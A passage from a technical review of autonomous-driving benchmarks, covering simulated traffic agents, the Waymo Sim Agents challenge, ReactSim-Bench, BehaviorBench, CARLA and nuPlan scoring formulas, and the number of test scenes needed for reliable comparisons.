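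Even comparing speeds is difficult without the code. Wu and colleagues measured the speeds of PufferDrive and GPUDrive themselves but took Gigaflow's from its paper. They list Gigaflow at 530,000 steps per second on eight processors, against 2.8 million for TerraZero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that Gigaflow ran at 530,000 before they began to discard uninformative steps, and at 1.2 million afterwards. By the second figure, TerraZero would be just over twice as fast as Gigaflow, rather than about five times as fast.

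### When a one-off simulation is the right tool

A small custom simulation can isolate a cause that a benchmark score hides. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which a car on the main road and a car facing a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. No cars collided, which would have looked like a perfect result in many benchmarks. But in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines and ran the scenes again, the cars' behaviour changed in only one scene. The policy had learned to negotiate, apparently without using the stop lines.

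Custom scenes can also show when a policy learns a skill during training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a highway and tested their policy at different stages of training. After a billion steps, only cars that started on the right got through, but after 100 billion, all of them did reliably. An average score over many kinds of road would have made that progress harder to see.

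Small simulations are also quick to train in. Training in a stripped-down version of Gigaflow with a single car took under 20 minutes, so the team could retrain repeatedly to catch new bugs. If researchers had to build every idea into a large suite before testing it, they would test fewer ideas.

Researchers choose the situation in a custom test, so the results are good evidence about a mechanism in that situation but poor evidence that a method is better than its rivals in general. To support the general claim, they should also use a test they did not design.

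To let others repeat an experiment without guessing, authors who release a custom simulation should include the code, the exact versions of its dependencies, the map, the starting positions and the program that controls the other traffic. The reward and the rule for ending an episode should be in a settings file that the code reads, because a prose description can differ from what the program does. Authors should also publish the trained weights and the seed and score of every run, including the bad ones. A short test with a known result would let newcomers check their installation before training for a week.

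Most groups can't maintain a small simulation for years, but they can archive a frozen copy with the software it needs. Anyone who later changes the task should rename it. When Jaeger and colleagues moved the CARLA benchmark longest6 to a newer version of the simulator, in which other cars drive two to three times as fast, they renamed it longest6 v2 and warned that scores on the two are not comparable. A company that can't publish its map can release the code with a substitute map and report results on both, so that outsiders can check the results on the substitute.

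## How should the other drivers in a benchmark behave?

Changing only the traffic can change a driving score as much as changing the policy. Distelzweig and colleagues ran a self-play policy through the same 1,000 scenes with different traffic. It averaged 59 points out of 100 among cars trained the same way and 37 among replayed human drivers. A driving benchmark therefore has to keep the same *traffic agents*, the models that control every road user except the ego vehicle (the car under test).

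### Four kinds of traffic agent

| Traffic agent | How it chooses its next move | If the ego vehicle does something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Repeats the recorded movement | Carries on, even into a collision |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Applies a formula to the car ahead | Brakes for whatever gets in front of it and ignores everything else |
| Imitation model | Predicts what a human would probably do next | Reacts, but less reliably the further the scene drifts from the recordings |
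| Self-play policy | Does what earned the most reward among copies of itself | Reacts, but may rely on conventions that the ego vehicle does not share |

Replayed drivers cannot react to the ego vehicle, so they keep to their recorded paths whatever it does. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that this makes them look far more aggressive than real drivers. The researchers find rule-based drivers too accommodating and want traffic that behaves somewhere in between.

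One option is to use imitation models, which learn to drive from recordings. SMART, which won Waymo's 2024 challenge, works much like a language model whose vocabulary consists of short movements instead of words. It predicts the next half-second of motion for every road user, the simulator carries it out, and SMART predicts again. Small errors can lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings, where it makes larger errors. When Distelzweig and colleagues let SMART drive the ego vehicle in difficult scenes, it caused a collision in 4% of them when SMART also drove the other cars, and in 36% when the other cars were very cautious. They suspect that SMART has not learned well how yielding drivers behave.

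Self-play policies get a lot of practice reacting, but only to one another. As the merge game showed, two groups of drivers can each coordinate perfectly among themselves and still crash when they meet.

### A car that follows but never negotiates

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration by the formula

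$$\dot v = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\bigr)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would like to drive, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap it would like to have. The exponent $\delta$ is usually 4. The first fraction reduces the acceleration as the car approaches its desired speed, and the second makes it brake when the gap is too small.

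Take a car driving at 10 m/s that would like to drive at 15. It is 20 metres behind the next car, would like a gap of 17 metres, and can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s²:

$$1.5\left[1-\left(\tfrac{10}{15}\right)^4-\left(\tfrac{17}{20}\right)^2\right] = 1.5\,(1-0.198-0.723)\approx 0.12\ \text{m/s}^2$$

It speeds up very gently, because the gap is only slightly larger than it needs. The desired gap depends on the traffic too:

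$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the gap in standing traffic, $T$ the time gap the driver prefers to keep behind the car ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. With $s_0$ at 2 metres, $T$ at 1.5 seconds and both cars at the same speed, $s^*$ is 17 metres, as in the example. If the car ahead is 2 m/s slower and $b$ is 3 m/s², the desired gap $s^*$ grows to about 21.7 metres, and the car brakes at about 0.56 m/s² instead of accelerating.

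The formula uses only the car's own speed, the gap and the closing speed. It ignores a driver waiting to merge from the side, so an IDM car neither opens a gap for that driver nor speeds up to close one. If the merging car squeezes in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, the IDM car suddenly brakes at 5.6 m/s². A planner (the program that drives the ego vehicle) can therefore do well in IDM traffic by forcing its way in, while a planner that waits for someone to make room may wait forever. Treiber and colleagues limited their model to a single lane and to situations where lane changes don't matter, so its weakness in a merge comes from using it outside those limits.

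### How Waymo measures realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the best-known test of whether simulated traffic looks human. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Montali and colleagues rejected two simpler measures: counting collisions, which rewards traffic that never moves, and measuring the distance from the recording, which penalises a driver who makes a different but equally sensible choice.

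They instead estimate how likely the simulation would be to produce the recorded behaviour. Suppose the recorded car was driving at 8 m/s at one moment. If about half of the simulated futures give it a similar speed, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 0.5, and if almost none do, the likelihood is close to zero. The real calculation is more involved, but a model still scores well by producing each kind of behaviour about as often as human drivers do.

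*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists the features that the challenge compares:

- **Motion:** speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if they carried on as they are.
- **Map:** leaving the road, and distance to its edge.

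A weighted average turns these into a score between 0 and 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more than ordinary closeness because they are safety-critical.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) compares test scores on the 2025 version. SMART-R1 scores highest at 0.7855, just ahead of TrajTok at 0.7852. Cars that keep their speed and direction score 0.3985 and the recorded driving scores 0.8330, so the best models have closed most of the gap between those two scores.

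Scores on Waymo's *sim agents* benchmark are not directly comparable across years. Its page announced a new collision check that treats vehicles as capsules rather than boxes. The 2025 version also checks for traffic-light violations, and *RLFTSim* (2026) had to recalculate older results with the new weights, assuming a perfect traffic-light score for every older model. The traffic simulator SUMO's 0.653 on the 2024 version therefore can't be ranked directly against SMART-R1's 0.7855.

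A high score is also weak evidence that traffic reacts correctly to an unusual move. The recording contains only what followed from the recorded car's actions. If the ego vehicle stops in the middle of a junction where the recorded car drove on, no recording shows what the others should do. Waymo's rules require entrants to keep the ego vehicle's model separate from the traffic model so that someone could later substitute a different ego vehicle, but the entrant supplies both models in the simulations that Waymo scores.

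Sensible driving can still get a low score. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road throughout, but it got a low map score because it did not make the same turn as the recorded car.

### What happens when the ego vehicle leaves the script

Zhang, Peng and colleagues published the missing test, *ReactSim-Bench*, in June 2026. They took scenes from nuPlan, used a planning model to propose other routes for the ego vehicle, and discarded routes that were physically impossible, left the road or barely affected anyone. People then checked that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a crash in the rest. That left 2,636 scenes. The ego vehicle changes its timing in 937 of them, for example by stopping, shifts sideways in 900, and heads in a different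 direction in 799.

In this test, the ego vehicle follows its new route whatever happens, and the traffic model controls everyone else. If the other cars replayed their recordings, 83% of the scenes would contain a collision with the ego vehicle. The table compares this test with one in which the model also drives the ego vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge. The last two columns show the number of traffic agents per scene that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault.

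| Traffic model | Average distance from the recording | Collisions when the model drives every car | Collisions when the ego vehicle departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CAT-K | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| Log replay | – | – | 0.983 |

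All the models react to some extent, since they collide much less than log replay does. But the three that stay closest to the recordings have 11 to 15 times as many collisions when they no longer control the ego vehicle. When a model controls every car, it can coordinate them, and the ego vehicle always does what the model predicted. Some of the increase must also come from the new routes, which the researchers selected to cause conflict.

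MTR strays three times as far from the recordings as SMART but avoids the ego vehicle almost as well, so realism and reaction are only loosely connected. Models generally reacted better when they updated their plans more than once a second, because they detected the ego vehicle's actions sooner. Earlier work on Waymo's challenge, however, found that infrequent updates made traffic more realistic, because fewer small errors accumulated. Tuning a model for Waymo's leaderboard may therefore make it worse at reacting.

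ReactSim-Bench checks whether reactions are safe, legal and physically possible, but not whether they are humanlike, so a simulated driver that brakes sharply whenever anyone comes near could score well. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test IDM or self-play traffic, so the most common alternatives to imitation have no scores.

### BehaviorBench: one planner, eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tests the ego vehicle's planner and varies the traffic around it. They built it because they considered the usual tests too easy. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, a rule-based planner called PDM scores 92 out of 100 even though it cannot change lanes. PDM assumes that everyone else will keep their present speed and direction, tries out 15 versions of the IDM with different target speeds, and picks the best.

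BehaviorBench has two sets of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Random1k is a random sample. Interactive1k contains the scenes with the highest *interactivity score*:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

Each $c_i$ measures one kind of difficulty in the recorded drive, $\tau_i$ is the level at which it counts in full, and $w_i$ is its weight. The number of road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's has a weight of 0.30 and counts in full at four. Time spent within three seconds of a collision has a weight of 0.20 and counts in full at six seconds. Changes of speed and of steering near others each have a weight of 0.15, and the number of road users nearby and the distance to the goal each have a weight of 0.10. The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 if the driver had to turn or change lanes and 0.5 otherwise. A scene halfway to every threshold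 would score 0.5 with a turn or lane change and 0.25 without one.

The traffic comes in eight kinds. Four are the IDM, SMART, log replay and a self-play policy trained with PPO on a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. The other four come from a second self-play network, which receives the weights of its own reward as an input and drives accordingly. Its settings are aggressive, cautious, normal and a mixture of the three. The aggressive setting has a speed limit of 45 m/s and a small penalty for collisions. The cautious one has a limit of 10 m/s and a penalty for coming within eight seconds of hitting the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always follow their recorded movements.

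A scene's score is

$$(1-C)(1-R)\,G\,\left(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,S_{\text{aligned}}+0.3\,S_{\text{centred}}\right)$$

$C$ is 1 if the ego vehicle caused a collision, $R$ is 1 if it left the road and $G$ is 1 if it reached its goal. Otherwise each is 0. The other terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how smoothly the car drove, how often it pointed along its lane and how close it stayed to the middle. The self-play policy typically gets 0.25, 0.77 and 0.63 for them in traffic made up of its copies:

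$$0.2\times0.25+0.5\times0.77+0.3\times0.63\approx0.62$$

A successful drive of this kind scores 62 points out of 100, or 0 if it ends in a crash. The table gives the average scores, rounded to whole points. "PDM + self-play" is a hybrid by Distelzweig and colleagues that uses PDM until all 15 of its options fail, then takes further options from the self-play policy.

| Planner | IDM | Self-play | SMART | Log replay | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixture |
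|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interactive1k** | | | | | | | | |
| IDM | 15 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| PDM | 24 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Self-play | 45 | 59 | 47 | 37 | 46 | 43 | 40 | 43 |
| SMART | 28 | 34 | 37 | 38 | 24 | 19 | 10 | 15 |
| PDM + self-play | 57 | 74 | 63 | 52 | 53 | 47 | 39 | 45 |
| **Random1k** | | | | | | | | |
| IDM | 55 | 59 | 53 | 51 | 50 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
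| PDM | 64 | 67 | 61 | 57 | 55 | 54 | 48 | 52 |
| Self-play | 58 | 65 | 57 | 53 | 58 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| SMART | 48 | 48 | 47 | 50 | 42 | 39 | 33 | 37 |
| PDM + self-play | 69 | 75 | 68 | 65 | 63 | 62 | 55 | 60 |

On Interactive1k, the self-play policy's score falls from 59.45 among its copies to 37.07 among replayed drivers. In one training run for which Distelzweig and colleagues give details, it reached its goal in 97% of scenes among its copies and 64% among replayed drivers, and it caused collisions in 0.5% and 21% of scenes respectively. Its comfort and lane-keeping hardly changed, so failed drives caused nearly all of the drop. Log replay exaggerates the problem, but the policy still caused collisions in 4% to 5% of scenes in the other six kinds of traffic.

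The ranking of planners depends on the scenes. Averaged over all eight kinds of traffic, the self-play policy scores 45 points on Interactive1k and PDM scores 20, but on Random1k both score 57. PDM is cautious, which is enough for ordinary driving, but it gets stuck where somebody has to claim a gap.

The ranking also depends on the traffic. On Random1k, PDM beats the self-play policy in the first four of the eight kinds of traffic and loses in the last four. Distelzweig and colleagues write that self-play beat every planner except their hybrid in all kinds of traffic on Interactive1k, but their table shows SMART slightly ahead in log replay, by a margin well within the variation between training runs. Averaging over all eight kinds of traffic also gives most of the weight to one family of drivers, because self-play produced five of the eight.

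Cautious traffic is the hardest for most of the planners. PDM reached its goal in only 9% of the Interactive1k scenes with cautious traffic. Drivers who always give way can block the road for everyone behind them. One cautious car waited at the entrance to a junction for an entire scene, and another reversed to make room for an aggressive one.

BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so it does not directly penalize a planner that would run every red light. The recorded drivers obeyed the lights, so in log replay they stop and go for reasons the planner cannot see. Some of the 21% may be collisions with drivers who had a green light. Distelzweig and colleagues remove cars that have reached their goals, partly to make up for the missing signals.

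### Would more self-play help?

Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps and tested them on Interactive1k during training. With the simple reward, the policy soon caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate in IDM traffic stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. The gap was even wider with a more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping. The experiment used small networks and only one kind of unfamiliar traffic, but it is good evidence that more practice with the same partners doesn't teach a policy to handle different ones.

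Gigaflow varied the other drivers by giving each car its own mix of rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues call this highly effective but object that it needs enormous amounts of training and that somebody still has to choose the range of rewards. The first objection looks weaker given that they trained their own network with adjustable rewards in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

Wei and colleagues later used the same recipe for the policy they set out to improve. Before any improvement, that policy averaged 58.5 on Interactive1k, compared with 45.1 for the plain self-play policy. With log replay, the scores were 55.7 and 37.1. The same network drives the traffic in four of the eight kinds of traffic, but the policy also scored higher than plain self-play in the other four.

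Despite its higher score, it reached its goal less often, in 68% of runs compared with 77% for the plain policy. Most of its failures came from hesitating until time ran out. It gained points by driving more smoothly and causing collisions in fewer runs (3.8% instead of 6.1%). In IDM traffic alone, though, Distelzweig and colleagues' version at the normal setting caused collisions in 3.7% of scenes, hardly fewer than the plain policy's 4.0%. Varied rewards seem to help, but they don't remove the problem.

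### Anchoring self-play to human driving

A different remedy is to keep self-play but penalise the policy for driving unlike a person. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues did this in two steps in June 2026. They first trained a simple imitator on a small amount of human driving. Then they trained a self-play policy from scratch to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

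$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary training objective. For each observation $o$, the imitator $\tau$ and the policy $\pi$ each assign a probability to every possible action. The penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The policy still learns from the reward to arrive safely, but when several ways of driving would give the same reward, the penalty pushes it towards human habits.

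As an earlier section reported, anchoring the policy to 30 minutes of human driving made at-fault collisions with replayed drivers much rarer. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. The anchored policy kept longer distances, gave way at junctions, and took longer to finish an average drive, 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. However, it left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

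On the Waymo measure, the 30-minute anchor raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. SMART, which learned from 52 days of driving, scored 0.755 but caused more than twice as many collisions among replayed drivers, so the more realistic traffic was again not safer.

Chang and colleagues used a much stronger anchor, the imitation model CAT-K, and also rewarded the policy for actions that CAT-K considered likely. The resulting policy, SPACeR, scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for CAT-K itself. For pedestrians and cyclists, the gain over ordinary self-play was larger, from 0.648 to 0.729. The quality of the anchor mattered little. Training with a tiny imitation model that scored 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732, which is consistent with the finding that half an hour of data is enough.

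SPACeR is also fast enough to serve as traffic in a benchmark that tests many planners. It simulates 212 scenes per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 22 for SMART. Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners and found that their scores agreed less with log replay when SPACeR drove the other cars than when CAT-K did. They take this as a sign that SPACeR reacts more, but it could also mean that SPACeR's traffic is inaccurate, because log replay is a poor standard for judging reactions. They give more convincing evidence from two scenes, in which the ego vehicle was in a collision when CAT-K drove the other cars but not when SPACeR did.

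Neither study tested its policy with people. In their place, Cornelisse and colleagues used replayed drivers, who cannot react, and IDM drivers, who react only to the car ahead. On the 200 most difficult scenes they could find, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though some of those crashes were almost impossible to avoid. Wei and colleagues' adaptation of the method barely changed the score on Interactive1k but added about three points on Random1k.

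### Choosing the traffic

How the other drivers should behave depends on what the benchmark is meant to show. Log replay is good enough to check whether a planner can follow a normal route, as long as the planner stays close to what the recorded driver did. The IDM is fine for queues on a single lane. Showing that a planner can negotiate with human drivers requires traffic that has passed tests of both realism and reaction, and SMART is among the few models with published results on both. Its reactions are far from reliable, but their weaknesses are known. Anchored self-play may be better, and running it through ReactSim-Bench would be a quick way to check.

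Even when the simulated traffic is good, a benchmark should include several kinds and report a separate score for each. Melting Pot does something similar with its varied groups of bots. A planner that scores 50 with all drivers can have the same average as one that scores 80 with familiar drivers and 20 with unfamiliar ones, but only the first would be a reasonable candidate for public roads, where it would meet many unfamiliar drivers.

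## How should a driving benchmark choose situations, score them and stay repeatable?

Realistic traffic adds little to a test if the ego vehicle never has to interact with it. In the most widely used planning test, the ego vehicle can score nearly full marks by staying in its lane and braking for obstacles.

### Situations that require interaction

nuPlan is a public benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test drive starts from a recorded situation and lasts 15 seconds, while the other cars either replay the recording or follow the IDM. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, selected a test set called Val14. It has 1,118 scenes of the 14 types in nuPlan's official contest, such as turns and stops, with up to 100 of each type.

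The same paper introduced PDM, the rule-based planner from the previous section. PDM combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to get 15 options, then scores them with a formula much like nuPlan's. If the best option would end in a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop. On Val14, it beat the best learned planner by 20 points, both in IDM traffic and among replayed drivers. A planner built on PDM won nuPlan's 2023 contest against 24 other teams.

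PDM scores well on Val14 even though it cannot change lanes, so most of the scenes evidently don't require lane changes. They hardly require anticipation either. When Dauner and colleagues removed PDM's forecast of other road users' motion, its score in IDM traffic fell only from 92 to 86. Two years later, *MDG* (2025) still listed PDM near the top of the table, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) described Val14 as mostly simple scenes with little interaction. Val14 is still a reasonable check of basic driving, but it can't show which of two good planners negotiates better.

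Keeping only the scenes in which PDM does badly does not necessarily select interactive ones. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* and found 51 scenes with scores below 60, none of which contained an interactive lane change. Twenty were simulation failures, such as a car that started off the road. In eight, the IDM cars behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. In 13, PDM made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other ten were collisions with replayed pedestrians, who could not react, or with merging IDM cars, which ignored the neighbouring lane.

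Hallgarten and colleagues instead edited nuPlan scenes to create interPlan, which has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. The ego vehicle has to get past roadworks, accidents or parked cars, cope with pedestrians who step out as it approaches, or change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the other drivers are assertive and brake for a merging car only once it is fully in their lane. PDM's score fell to 42, still the best among existing planners.

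These results suggest that a driver that ignores interaction must fail a test of interaction. SMAC had a similar problem, because blind teams won without the ability it was supposed to test. Before releasing a driving benchmark, its designers should run a control driver that has every skill except the one they want to measure. This driver should be able to change lanes and overtake, but assume that everyone else keeps going as before, whatever it does. PDM is not quite the right control, because it would fail to change lanes even on an empty road. Any scene that the control driver solves should not count towards an interaction score.

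The designers must also show that each remaining scene can be solved. In a recorded scene, the original driver's success is good evidence of this, but interPlan's edited scenes lack such evidence. BehaviorBench starts from recordings and comes close to satisfying the rule, since PDM does far worse on the benchmark's interactive scenes than on its random ones.

### One number or several?

CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies two quantities. On route $i$, the *driving score* is

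$$R_i \times P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ a coefficient for their severity. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives these coefficients:

| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 |
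| Running a red light | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 |
| Staying blocked until a scenario times out | 0.40 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | Up to 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |

Distance driven off the road earns nothing. Suppose a car completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light:

$$80 \times \frac{1}{1+0.70+0.40} = \frac{80}{2.1} \approx 38$$

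The overall result is the average of the route scores.

Until March 2025, CARLA multiplied the score by a penalty for every infraction. It changed the formula because teams had found that they could score more by stopping early. Under the old formula, a car that commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, each multiplying its score by 0.7, has $30 \times 0.7^3 \approx 10$ points after 30% of the route but only $100 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 3$ at the end. Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 0.4 per infraction, the same car has $30/(1 + 3 \times 0.4) \approx 14$ points after 30% and $100/(1 + 10 \times 0.4) = 20$ at the end, so it scores more by finishing the route.

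The new formula still gives very different drives the same score. A car scores 50 if it finishes the route but hits a pedestrian, finishes but runs four stop signs, or drives perfectly but stops halfway. Each additional crash also lowers the score by less than the one before. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 41 points and the tenth by about one.

nuPlan's score has the opposite structure. It takes a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision, then reduces the result, usually to zero, for serious failures such as causing a crash. In interPlan, the average also includes the share of required lane changes that the car completed. PDM never reached the right lane in any of the 30 lane-change scenes, but it drove safely and smoothly, so it scored 62. Another rule-based planner, IDM+MOBIL, reached the right lane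 52% of the time but averaged only 54, because it avoided collisions in only 80% of the scenes. A missed exit is better than a crash, so this ranking may be defensible, but readers who see only the averages won't know that the winner never did what the test asked.

Some benchmarks report several measures. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with learned drivers and added two measures. The success rate is the share of scenes with a score above zero, and the all-core pass rate is the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5, so comfort cannot compensate for poor progress. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes that each test one situation, reports a driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

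Separate measures make it harder to name a winner, so a benchmark still needs one main score. The most transparent choice is the share of drives in which the car reaches its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road. The benchmark should report comfort, speed and rule violations separately.

Authors must name the scoring formula as well as the scenes. Marvi and colleagues report 99.12% on Val14, but that figure is meant to be the share of goals reached without a collision, not nuPlan's score, so it cannot be compared with PDM's 92. They also report a collision rate of 9.53%, which cannot be a share of the same drives.

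### Scoring the effects on everyone else

None of these scores counts drivers whom the ego vehicle delays but does not hit. In a double merge, a car that forces its way across can finish quickly and safely while a queue forms behind it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VehicleArena*, measured this cost. Their benchmark puts language models in charge of cars in the traffic simulator SUMO, where they drive passengers who also make requests, such as slowing down or turning off the music. It has 112 test tasks, including 32 in which four such cars share the road. For each task, the researchers also ran a reference drive with SUMO's own driver in the ego vehicle and the same setup for everyone else. The change in the rate of failed trips among the other vehicles is

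$$\Delta N = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{v}\left(r_v^{\text{SUMO}} - r_v^{\text{test}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of other vehicles with a trip to complete, and $r_v$ is 1 if vehicle $v$ arrives on time and 0 if not. If 95 of 100 vehicles arrive in the reference drives and 90 arrive with the tested driver, $\Delta N$ is 5 percentage points.

In the shared-road tasks, every tested driver lowered the other vehicles' arrival rate, an effect that needs its own measure. A benchmark that counted only crashes and traffic violations would have ranked the model GPT-5.6-Sol first. It had no collisions in any of the 112 tasks and the best driving-quality score on shared roads, 87.2 out of 100. But it averaged 11 km/h, completed 9.4% of its own trips on shared roads and, of the seven models compared, imposed the largest overall burden on surrounding traffic.

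The size of these effects depends on the setup. The deadline is normally only ten seconds after the last required SUMO-controlled vehicle arrives in the reference drive, so a short delay can make a trip fail. Some passengers also asked their drivers to go slowly. PufferDrive's self-play policies are very different drivers from language models that issue occasional commands, and might do better or worse.

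Yang and colleagues also measure delays, but count only increases, so that time saved by one driver cannot cancel out time lost by another. This is fair to the delayed driver, but it also makes random variation look like harm. The other three language-model cars may drive differently each time, so some vehicles would arrive later in a second run even with the same ego driver. Repeating the reference drive would show how much delay to expect from chance alone.

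### How many scenes are enough?

Suppose a policy has no collisions in 1,000 independent scenes. If its true collision rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

The policy could therefore still crash once in about 330 scenes, which is less than an hour of driving at nine seconds per scene. Smaller tests give much weaker evidence. PDM had no collisions in interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes, but that result is compatible with a collision rate as high as 9.5%. With ten episodes, the number used in the SMARTS experiments, a result of no collisions would be compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

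Comparing two policies takes more scenes. Suppose one collides in 0.8% of scenes and the other in 0.4%. We want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of scenes per policy is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these rates,

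$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.00794+0.00398)}{0.004^2} \approx 5{,}800$$

With 1,000 scenes, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 21%, even though one policy is twice as safe as the other. The 10,000 scenes used in several PufferDrive papers would be enough. But the number of scenes needed grows as policies improve, and distinguishing 0.08% from 0.04% takes about 59,000.

Running both policies on the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. In the best case, the safer policy fails only on scenes where the other one also fails, and roughly 2,000 scenes are enough. Researchers can check how close they are to this case only if the benchmark publishes results for each scene.

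These calculations assume independent scenes, but recorded scenes often come in groups. Two clips from the same drive may share a junction, the weather, a traffic jam and even some of the same cars. If a planner fails in one because it misjudges that junction, it will probably fail in the other. With $m$ scenes per drive and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the number of scenes needed grows by a factor of

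$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten scenes per drive and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 scenes provide as much information as about 530 independent ones. The comparison above then needs about 11,000 scenes instead of 5,800. The correlation of 0.1 is an example, and designers would need to estimate the real value from test results. Designers should also label each scene with its drive, keep whole drives out of the training data, and calculate uncertainty by resampling drives rather than scenes. Counting cars rather than scenes creates a similar problem, since one crash usually involves two cars.

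Adding test scenes also doesn't reduce random variation between training runs. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their hybrid planner three times and tested it on the same 1,000 interactive scenes. When the other drivers were replayed, its score had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points out of 100 between training runs. Testing one trained network on a million scenes would measure that network very precisely but provide little information about the method that produced it.

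### Keeping the test the same

A driving benchmark should freeze its scenes, traffic agents, physics and scoring program together under one version number, because names such as "interPlan" soon become ambiguous. The original interPlan has 80 scenes, but *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a 335-scene version. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) introduces InterPlan-LongTail, a different test that also has 80 scenes. CARLA numbers its leaderboard versions and warns against comparing scores from 2.0 and 2.1, although the routes are the same.

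Researchers can tune a planner to public scenes, even without meaning to, so the final test should use hidden ones. In its 2025 contests, Waymo withheld the true outcomes of the test scenes and allowed most entrants three test submissions every 30 days. That works for predictions, which entrants can compute on their own machines and upload. A planner has to react while the test runs, so the organisers must run it. CARLA runs planners on a standard type of rented cloud machine and allows 20 submissions a month. The benchmark should hide some traffic agents as well as scenes, or developers will learn to exploit the public ones. Once the organisers retire a hidden set, publishing it would let outsiders check it for mistakes.

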